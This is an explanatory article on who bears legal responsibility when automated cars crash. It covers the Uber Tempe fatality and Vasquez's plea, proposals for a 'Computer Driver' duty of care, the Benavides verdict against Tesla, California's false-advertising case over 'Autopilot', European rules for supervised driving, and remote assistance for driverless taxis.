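William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman note in a 2023 Jurist commentary, *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, that Uber described its car as Level 4 but gave the backup driver the same duty to intervene that the driver of a Level 2 Tesla has. Houck calls the Uber car Level 3 in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post for the Arizona State Law Journal.

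Level 3 fits the car least well, because Uber prohibited Vasquez from looking away and its system gave her no useful warning. In the terms Bryant Walker Smith proposed for the standard, the car had an aspirational level of 4 and a functional level close to 2.

The NTSB noted that it may not be obvious whether the person or the computer controls a test car, or whether they share control. In the United States, a federal agency regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. A test car that a computer drives and a person supervises can fall into a gap between federal and state rules. Arizona had required little of companies that wanted to test there.

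### The outcome for Uber and for Vasquez

Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether Uber had been negligent or whether its system was defective.

The local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the charging decision to Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but did not explain why. She thought the collision video probably gave an inaccurate picture of events, and recommended that an expert analyse what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

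The case then returned to Maricopa County, where Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. The conviction was an "undesignated felony", which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

Vasquez's lawyers said that she was looking at an Uber messaging app on her work phone while the television programme played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. They argued that Uber should share the blame, because a crash was bound to happen with only one employee in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Because of the plea, no jury chose between these accounts, and the case produced no ruling on how much of the fault belongs to a person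 who supervises an automated car.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) opens with the Tempe crash. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the person protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

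Elish's main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. On Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors, which kept the autopilot from working normally, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Early news coverage focused on the operators' and pilots' errors.

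Blame does not always fall on the operator. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed its software. By the time the public learned of the accidents, investigators had spent months on them and traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after highly publicised accidents.

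The early reaction in Tempe fits that pattern. Well before the NTSB had published any findings about the software, the police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the backup driver.

The idea fits Vasquez's own position less well. She could have switched the system off at any moment by braking or steering, nothing blocked her view, and she had been trained for this situation. Unlike the pilots of Flight 447, who were trying to save their aircraft, she was not watching the road. But she had no say in how the software handled emergencies, whether the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was active, or whether a second person was in the car. The NTSB also wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, which was her job, and that they get worse as the system gets better.

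In a human-factors analysis, Visual Expert accuses the NTSB of contradicting this evidence by concluding that Vasquez caused the crash. The criticism has some merit, because the board called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and still named it as the probable cause. But complacency explains why a driver might look away from the road better than it explains why a television programme was already playing when the car reached the public road. That argument is weaker if she was reading work messages, as her lawyers said.

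*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes a study of 26 other backup drivers, which found that drivers coped with unreliable software by taking over early and sharing informal advice. These workarounds can hide a system's defects from the company and regulators, who may notice a weakness only when a driver fails to compensate for it.

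Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, but her concept also partly describes the legal outcome. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but she alone faced a criminal charge, even though Uber's decisions had made her almost the only safeguard.

### A duty of care for the "computer driver"

Widen and Koopman propose that state legislatures create a legal fiction called the Computer Driver, much as the law already treats a company as a person. In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, they would let a court or jury find the Computer Driver negligent whenever it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human would in similar circumstances. Software cannot pay damages, so the rule works only if the law makes a company, most naturally the manufacturer, liable for the Computer Driver's negligence.

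Under this rule, Herzberg's family could have argued simply that a careful driver would have slowed down for a person crossing the road. A product liability claim might have required experts to explain why the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and to propose a reasonable alternative design. Koopman argues in a video lecture, *Defining a Computer Driver for Automated Vehicle Accountability* (2023), that product liability is not enough to hold companies accountable.

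The proposal also has a constitutional purpose. If the law treats the driving system only as equipment, authority over liability for bad driving could pass from the states to the federal government, which regulates equipment. Widen and Koopman (2023) argue in *Winning the Imitation Game* that treating the system as a driver keeps that authority with the states.

The standard of a careful human driver may be too low for driving software. Uber's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, while an attentive person might not have noticed her until 3.9 seconds before. A jury that considered only what a person would have done could ignore the software's extra 1.7 seconds of warning. Product liability could still apply to the software's failure to use that time if the design was defective.

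Under this standard, an automated system would be negligent each time it made a mistake that no careful person would make, even if it crashed less often than people do. Manufacturers could object that this is too strict, but a human driver with an excellent record also has to pay for a careless crash, and an injured person has no reason to accept less because the driver was a computer.

### Shared control and the grace period

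Koopman's lecture distinguishes four situations: conventional driving, fully autonomous driving, testing, and a "supervisory" mode in which a person oversees the computer. The first two are simple because only one driver is responsible. The supervisory mode, the "awkward middle", can include both Level 2 and Level 3 features. The aim is to make clear at every moment whether the person or the computer has the duty of care.

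Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, propose rules for when responsibility passes from the computer to the person and when the person is contributorily negligent, meaning partly to blame through their own carelessness. Without such limits, a manufacturer could answer almost any claim by saying that the person should have intervened, a defense Widen and Koopman call an "overbroad liability shield".

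The scheme's two central requirements are that the car monitor the driver effectively and that the driver intervene when they could reasonably be expected to know that they should. Under these requirements, Vasquez would be partly at fault for the Tempe crash, because anyone watching the road would have known to brake. But Uber would find it hard to shift all the blame to her, because its camera recorded her without alerting anyone that she was looking away.

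The division would have made little difference to Herzberg's family. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, so Uber would probably have been liable for Vasquez's mistakes as well as its software's. The division matters much more when the person behind the wheel is a private owner, who may have limited insurance and no employer to pay the claim.

In their Jurist commentary, Widen and Koopman ask whether a Level 3 driver could be liable immediately after a takeover request, or only after a grace period such as the 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157. No American state has adopted that regulation. Even in Europe, it regulates the car and leaves the driver's duties to national law, so a legal grace period would protect drivers more than the UN rule does.

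A fixed period would be easy for a court to apply, but the slowest drivers in the takeover experiments took longer than 10 seconds. Widen and Koopman themselves point out that the car might issue its takeover request when the situation is already "untenable or unrecoverable".

A fixed period could also protect a driver who sees a child in the road two seconds after the request and does nothing for another eight. The duty to intervene in obvious danger would cover that case. But after many crashes a manufacturer could argue that the danger had been obvious, the kind of dispute a fixed period is meant to prevent.

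A grace period would have made no difference for Vasquez. She had a duty to watch the road whether or not the car alerted her, and its only alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

### Whether existing tort law is enough

Widen and Koopman write that the automated vehicle industry has repeatedly said existing law is sufficient. Houck reports that Mercedes took a similar position in 2023, saying established liability law would determine who was responsible for crashes involving its Level 3 system.

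There is a good case for this view. Negligence law is flexible, and juries in most American states can already divide fault among several parties. Uber compensated Herzberg's family without a new statute, and in 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. A statute written for today's systems might also be a poor fit for later ones.

A settlement sets no precedent, so the next victim's family would face the same uncertainty. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* predicts that leaving the question to the courts would significantly delay legal certainty and could produce inconsistent results across jurisdictions. State laws could also be inconsistent if each state wrote its own version. To make it easier for states to adopt a common version, Widen and Koopman (2024) published their rules as proposed statutory language, with technical definitions.

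Existing law probably works well enough when a large company employs the backup driver and wants to settle. It is less reliable when a private driver and a manufacturer blame each other and the injured person cannot afford software experts. The Computer Driver rule would help most in those cases.

### A new legal role for the Level 3 driver

Mukherjee and colleagues summarise an analysis of Level 3 by Rachum-Twaig and Perl, who also think that existing law leaves the human driver's responsibility unclear. Rachum-Twaig and Perl propose a new legal role, the "supervisor", whose liability would depend on whether the system had provided adequate alerts and data about the road and its own condition.

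This would give manufacturers a strong reason to improve their warnings, because a poor warning would weaken their case against the driver. It also avoids a fixed number of seconds, so a court could find eight seconds adequate on an empty road but inadequate in heavy traffic.

The difficulty with the rule is that a person may be careless even when the system gives no warning. If it had applied in Tempe, Vasquez could have argued that she owed nothing because the only alert came too late, although anyone looking ahead could have seen Herzberg. The rule suits a Level 3 driver better, because the manufacturer has told that driver not to watch the road. For that driver, though, "supervisor" is a misleading name, because it suggests the constant watching that Level 3 is supposed to make unnecessary.

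Drivers may also confuse the two roles. Mukherjee and colleagues quote NHTSA guidance that a very capable Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may look the same to the average driver. A rule that gives drivers different duties at each level would depend on the car making clear which mode it is in.

### Criminal liability at Level 3

Legal uncertainty is more serious for drivers in criminal cases than in civil ones, because insurance can cover damages but not a conviction. In their Jurist commentary, Widen and Koopman warn that the manufacturer's stated automation level does not bind a criminal court. Without a statute, a court could hold a Level 3 driver responsible for a crash that happened while the system was driving, whatever Mercedes writes in an owner's manual or press release.

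Their evidence is the prosecutions of Vasquez and of a Tesla driver in California. In both cases, prosecutors treated the person as ultimately responsible even though the automation was steering and braking. Widen and Koopman object that prosecutors ignored automation complacency when they decided to bring charges, although it may have helped both drivers avoid prison.

Neither case closely matches Level 3. Uber employed Vasquez to watch the road, and Tesla required the driver in the other case to do the same. A Level 3 driver who reads a book is doing what the manufacturer allows, so a prosecutor would find it much harder to show gross carelessness. Both cases ended in pleas, which do not bind later courts. The warning is still reasonable, because a driver cannot be sure of the outcome until a legislature or an appeal court decides. The United Kingdom has chosen to settle the point with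 a statute that gives users immunity from many driving offences.

Widen and Koopman ask, but do not answer, whether the manufacturer should be criminally liable when the driver is not. Their examples are a car whose speeding amounts to a felony and one that runs a red light and kills someone, in both cases without a takeover request. The decision not to charge Uber shows how hard the question may be to answer in practice, even when investigators have documented a company's failings in detail.

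### Criminal liability in the European Union

Gless and Ligeti (2023) address a similar gap in Europe in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union*. The EU has common technical standards for approving Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles and has worked on civil liability, but its strategy did not cover criminal liability. They call this reliance on technical standards "legality by design" and argue that the EU should add rules on who is criminally liable when an automated vehicle causes serious harm.

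The gap comes partly from the principle of individual guilt, the basis of European criminal law since the nineteenth century. A person can be punished only for their own wrongdoing, and several countries, including Germany, do not accept that a company can commit a crime. If the Tempe crash had happened in Germany, prosecutors could not have charged Uber itself. They would have had to find an individual, such as a manager or engineer, whose own carelessness caused the death, which is difficult when many people each made a small part of the system.

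National laws are also diverging. France adopted rules on criminal liability for automated driving in 2021, and the British law commissions recommended their own in 2022. Without a common approach, someone who drives a Level 3 car across a border could face different criminal duties in each country.

EU legislators have reasons to be cautious about using criminal law, which is supposed to be a last resort and is available to the EU only under specific conditions. The threat of prosecution could also make companies and engineers less willing to share information after a crash. The detailed reconstruction of the Tempe crash depended on data that Uber gave the NTSB. A narrow offence, such as knowingly hiding a safety defect from the approval authority, would reduce that risk because it would punish concealment rather than honest mistakes in design. But it would not have covered most of Uber's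 failings in Tempe, which involved poor judgement and weak supervision.

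## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

In Tempe, Uber paid a trained employee to watch its software for mistakes. Tesla's customers do a similar job in their own cars, supervising software that does nearly all of the driving. *Autopilot*, the older of Tesla's two systems, combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, or FSD, also follows a route, makes turns and handles city streets.

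Tesla classifies both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) as Level 2. Because the SAE levels depend on the designer's intent, FSD can become far more capable and remain Level 2 as long as Tesla tells the driver to supervise. Courts and regulators have had to decide how far that classification protects Tesla when a driver stops watching.

### What the supervised system does

FSD can start from a parked position, change lanes, turn left and right, steer around obstacles and stop at the destination, according to Tesla's release notes of July 2026, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.21.100* (2026). In its manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla allows owners to use FSD on any type of road, including residential streets, but warns that the driver may have to intervene on narrow roads with oncoming cars, in construction zones and at complex intersections. Mercedes's Drive Pilot handled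 little more than motorway traffic jams, yet it was Level 3 because its user could look away.

Some owners use FSD for 95 per cent of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*. Tesla began sending version 15 to a first group of customers on 21 November 2026. Tesla says critical interventions, in which a person has to step in for safety, have become 25 times rarer, but Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company gave no baseline. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, cites the news site Electrek's estimate of roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions.

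On that estimate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need to make a critical intervention about once every four years, compared with about once every two months with the previous version. The figures are rough, but they show why a better Level 2 system can be harder to supervise. The driver has to stay alert through years of uneventful driving and then respond within seconds.

### How Tesla monitors drivers and describes the level

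A cabin camera checks whether the driver is attentive, and the car gives escalating warnings if they are not. Tesla improved its eye tracking in early 2026, including for drivers who wear glasses, according to EV Inventory's *Tesla 2026.2 Release Notes*. Before using FSD, owners must watch a tutorial and take a quiz.

If a driver keeps ignoring the warnings, the system switches off for the rest of the trip, which is called a *strikeout*. According to the 2024 release notes described in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v12.4* (2024), five strikeouts led to a suspension from FSD.

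Tesla tells customers that none of these features make the car fully autonomous "or replace you as the driver". It has told regulators the same, writing to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in late 2020 that its system for city streets was Level 2. California requires a special permit to test Level 3 to 5 systems on public roads, so this classification let Tesla release the software to customers without one.

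### The crash and verdict in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. The parties agreed on most of what happened next, according to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62 mph (100 km/h). The car kept steering and displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake. About a minute later, McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car neither sounded a warning nor braked. It drove through a T-junction into the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing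 Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

McGee accepted that he was responsible for watching the road. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. Both sides agreed that he could have avoided the crash or made it less severe if he had done what a Level 2 driver is supposed to do.

The claim against Tesla was that its design and warnings had made such a lapse more likely and more dangerous. McGee received 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot back on. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. It also let drivers use Autopilot on two-lane country roads, although the manual said that Autosteer, its steering feature, was only for highways and limited-access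 roads.

Tesla replied that at Level 2 the driver decides whether conditions are suitable for the system. This accurately describes the SAE standard, but the standard does not settle whether a reasonable manufacturer would have left that decision to a driver with 23 strikeouts.

In a broader investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA found a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority", meaning that the car did much of the driving but did little to keep the driver attentive. Tesla responded with a recall in 2023. An expert for the injured parties thought that the software issued in the recall would probably have prevented the crash, because McGee would already have been suspended from using Autopilot.

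The evidence that Tesla had misled McGee was weaker. Tesla had released a video stating that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", but there was no evidence that McGee had seen it. He testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, but also that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving. The same expert admitted having no empirical data that the name "Autopilot" confused users. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

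In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports total compensation of about $129 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports Tesla's share as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish and deter, which Tesla alone must pay.

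The jury put most of the fault on the driver, as the Level 2 classification would suggest, but it also held Tesla liable for how it had designed the driver's role. This was only one jury's view, and two California juries had sided with Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023.

### The appeal and the industry's reply

Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

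The fullest statement of the industry's position is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business associations joined. According to the brief, the injured parties faulted the car for lacking three things:

- a restriction on where Autopilot could operate;
- a camera to monitor the driver;
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

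The Chamber replies that none of these was standard in 2019 and that Florida law judges a design by the technology of its time. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. It fears that companies will leave out safety technology if providing one feature makes them liable for omitting others.

The argument about braking is fair, since Uber had struggled with the same trade-off in Tempe. The other two omissions are harder to defend as the state of the art, because General Motors had offered both missing features in Super Cruise since 2017. But they were available on one expensive model, so ordinary buyers may not have expected them.

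The punitive damages may be more vulnerable on appeal. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify them. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, a cap that would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million.

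In October 2025, according to Electrek, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had said did not exist. Without that data, the injured parties would have known less about what the car had detected. German law tries to prevent such gaps in evidence at Level 3 by requiring cars to record each time control passes between the driver and the system, but drivers of Level 2 cars may depend on whatever data the manufacturer chooses to store.

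Tesla has since settled other cases, including one over the 2023 death of a driver whose Model S hit a fire engine at about 70 mph with Autopilot on. The judge had allowed a fraudulent misrepresentation claim to proceed and had found the name "Autopilot" misleading, according to the Chinese news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (凤凰网, 2026). Because of the settlement, which was confidential, no jury considered how much the name had contributed to the crash.

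Legislation could also change the outcome of future cases. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

### California's case over the product names

The California DMV, which licenses vehicle manufacturers and dealers, accused Tesla of false advertising for presenting Level 2 cars as if they could drive themselves. It did not have to prove that a misleading name had caused a crash. Its evidence included the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and Tesla's statement that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

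Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had taken no action, so the company had relied on the agency's implicit approval. It also argued that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023).

An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025, found both names misleading, and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December, the department accepted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". It stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing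 and avoided suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

Tesla nevertheless sued in February 2026 to overturn the California DMV's false advertising ruling. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* quotes the company's complaint that the department "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers who felt misled sue as a group.

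The DMV's case changed what Tesla calls its systems but not how they drive or how closely they monitor the driver. The change may help a new buyer understand the driver's role, but it probably does less for an owner who has learned from months of smooth driving that the car rarely needs help.

### When the system switches off just before impact

After a crash, investigators need to know whether the system was on, but it can switch off in the last second before impact. In June 2022, NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit stopped emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact. In the Benavides crash, it did so about 1.65 seconds before impact, with a visual alert and no recorded cause. That is less than the average response time in the takeover experiments, and at 62 mph the car covered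 only about 46 metres.

Some critics suspected that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off before a crash so the company could deny that the system had been driving. NHTSA did not find that Tesla had done this. A system may also shut down because it can no longer interpret the scene or because the driver brakes or steers. Whatever the reason, a record of only what was on at the moment of impact would be misleading about who had been controlling the car.

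NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. A crash counts if the driving automation system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, so a shutdown in the last second does not remove the crash from the data. Tesla uses a shorter window for its own Autopilot safety statistics, counting crashes in which the system switched off within five seconds before impact.

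The longer window also includes some crashes that the system did not cause. A driver might switch it off, drive normally for 20 seconds and then run into another car. The window is therefore useful for choosing which crashes to examine, but not for establishing fault.

A company's reporting duties under the order depend on the level of automation. As amended in 2025, the order requires reports of serious crashes at Level 2 and above, including those in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, companies must also report less serious crashes, including those with more than $1,000 of property damage, which they report monthly. A scraped bumper may therefore be reportable for a driverless taxi but not for a private Tesla running closely related software.

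The published reports leave out much of what a court or researcher would want to know. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data shows driver assistance was engaged when a car crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man, but that the company had the details redacted. *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother* (Lambert, 2026) describes the same problem after a fatal crash in Alabama. In both cases, it is unclear from the public data whether the driver was using Autopilot or FSD. Because of the 30-second window, "engaged" does not necessarily mean the system was still steering at impact.

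A system can also control only part of the driving. When McGee pressed the accelerator, the cruise control stopped limiting his speed, but Autosteer kept steering. In another crash, a Tesla hit a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. To divide responsibility in such cases, investigators need separate records of steering, braking and acceleration, as well as the driver's actions.

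### UN Regulation 171 and "Level 2++"

In Europe, FSD needs type approval. The main rules are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), issued by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). They cover systems that the regulation equates with SAE Level 2 and keep the driver responsible for controlling the car.

The car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver ignores its warnings, the car must come to a complete stop. A Level 3 car also stops when nobody answers a takeover request, so an onlooker could not distinguish Level 2 from Level 3 by the stop alone.

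In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed wider rules that allow a car to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it on other roads, including city streets. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objects that the rules would allow systems informally called "Level 2++", which do almost all of the driving but leave the driver fully responsible.

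ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) concludes that the rules blur the line between assistance and automation. Its argument is based on automation complacency, in which drivers become inattentive but must still intervene in a split second when the system fails. The car can check where drivers are looking but not whether they are thinking about the road.

UNECE had already acknowledged both problems in the 2024 regulation. It wrote that drivers are likely to supervise a better system less closely, and that driver monitoring could not directly detect when their minds had wandered. In response, it required warnings, clear information for drivers and continued monitoring by the manufacturer. It also relied on drivers to compensate in situations the system could not handle. The council's objection is strongest on this last point, because drivers become less attentive as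 the system improves.

Tesla's main reply is that supervised automation is already safer than ordinary driving. It claims seven times fewer major and minor collisions with FSD on. Lambert (2026) notes in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that the comparison is with an estimated American average. This comparison can favour FSD if Teslas are newer than the average car, or if their owners take over in the hardest situations. It also measures the system and its supervisor together, so it can't show how safe the software would be alone. If the benefit is real, though, a rule that kept these systems off the road would lead to avoidable deaths, which the council would have to weigh against the danger of inattention.

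The introduction to Regulation 171 also states that companies should not market a system using terms that national authorities consider misleading. In October 2026, Germany's transport ministry called "Full Self-Driving" misleading because the system does not take over the whole driving task. During talks in September, Tesla had offered to rename it "Tesla Assisted Driving", and it now uses that name in Europe. In the United States, Tesla still sells "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for $99 a month.

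Tesla and the ministry also agreed that the system should exceed the speed limit by no more than 10 per cent, and Germany now supports approval across the EU. The version approved in the Netherlands can reportedly exceed the detected limit by up to 50 per cent. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, the maximum would be 55 km/h under the agreement and 75 km/h in the Dutch version. The driver would be legally responsible for the speed in either case, even if the software chose it.

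Europe has no equivalent of the American 30-second rule for these crashes. The 2024 regulation defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision with an injury or an inflated airbag while the system is in "on" mode. That mode includes standby, so the definition would cover a crash in which the system had stopped steering but was waiting to resume, but it might not cover one in which the system had switched off completely a second earlier. ETSC wants an independent EU agency to investigate crashes, and says Europe is "driving blind" compared with the United States.

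### From supervised cars to driverless taxis

Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. The employee could stop the car but had no steering wheel or pedals. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla instead put a driver behind the wheel. In January 2026, it began carrying some passengers in Austin with no employee on board.

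Version 15 of FSD, the software in customers' cars, shares the part that interprets camera images with Tesla's taxi service. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, says the taxis also run version 15, but customers' cars still need a driver (Schock, 2026, *FSD 15 ist da*).

The table shows how the classification changes with the role Tesla gives the person. The levels are inferences from the SAE definitions.

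| Arrangement | Who watches for the software's mistakes | Level | Crashes reportable under the federal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's car with FSD | The owner, who can steer and brake | 2 | Serious ones |
| Taxi with an employee behind the wheel | The employee, who can steer and brake | 2 if Tesla intends constant supervision | Serious ones |
| Taxi with an employee in the passenger seat | The employee, who can only stop the car | 4 by intent, but disputable in practice | Serious and many minor ones |
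| Taxi with no employee on board | Nobody in the car | 4 | Serious and many minor ones |

The employee in the passenger seat of Tesla's Austin taxis is the hardest to classify. Tesla has reported crashes of these taxis as involving an automated driving system, which fits a design meant to work without a driver. But if safety depended on the employee noticing mistakes, the car was functionally closer to Uber's test car in Tempe. The employee also had fewer ways to prevent a crash than Uber's backup driver, because the employee could stop the car but not steer it out of the way.

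Removing the employee requires no change to the software, but the taxi can no longer rely on a person in the car to handle what the software cannot. The estimated distance between critical interventions is 50,000 miles, while American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. Many of the situations that led to critical interventions would not have ended in a crash if the driver had not intervened, and a taxi can keep to streets where the software does well. Still, an intervention rate that seems impressive in a supervised car may not be good enough for one with nobody at the wheel.

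*Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla promises to bring unsupervised driving to customers' cars in 2027. The date is doubtful, because Musk has repeatedly predicted full autonomy within one to three years since 2013, according to the encyclopaedia article *Tesla Autopilot*. Such a feature would be Level 3 if the owner still had to answer takeover requests, and Level 4 if not. An owner who had used FSD for years might notice little difference on an ordinary trip, but for the first time Tesla would not require them to watch the road.

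## Driverless taxis that get help from remote staff

A taxi with no employee on board may still get help from a person in a distant office. All seven American companies that Senator Edward Markey questioned in 2026 employ such staff, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States and classifies its system as Level 4.

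### Advice and control

In remote assistance, staff give advice or permission to a car that keeps driving itself, while in remote driving they steer and brake the car from elsewhere. The California DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it had aligned its definitions of both terms with SAE International's, after companies objected that its draft did not match industry standards.

A remote driver needs an almost live picture of the road and has to react in time, whereas a remote assistant can take several seconds to answer a question because the car still has to avoid collisions in the meantime. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the staff who help Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers, for example about an unusual road closure. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make itself safe, perhaps by pulling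 off the freeway.

Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. In *Advice, not control* (2026), the company writes that its staff respond to requests from the cars and do not continuously monitor any vehicle.

### How a Waymo car gets help

A Waymo car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if it could proceed by itself. Software passes the request to an available agent who is certified for that kind of question. The agent might check whether the cabin is clean, answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car then decides whether to use the advice. In one example Waymo published, the car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

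The exchange usually lasts seconds, and the agent then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that the cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. A more senior team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions, the police and towing.

Waymo's staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a moving car. But the company has built a tool for a car that has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A staff member could use it to prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph (3 km/h), at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

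Tesla goes further and lets its remote staff, as a last resort, drive a stationary taxi out of a difficult position at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). The table compares what six companies told Markey.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | One-way delay in the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise; prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Median of 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 abroad |
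| Tesla | Advise; drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Advise | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| May Mobility | Advise; approve manoeuvres the car proposes | Michigan | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Nuro | Advise | United States | 200 milliseconds |
| Aurora (trucks) | Advise | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |

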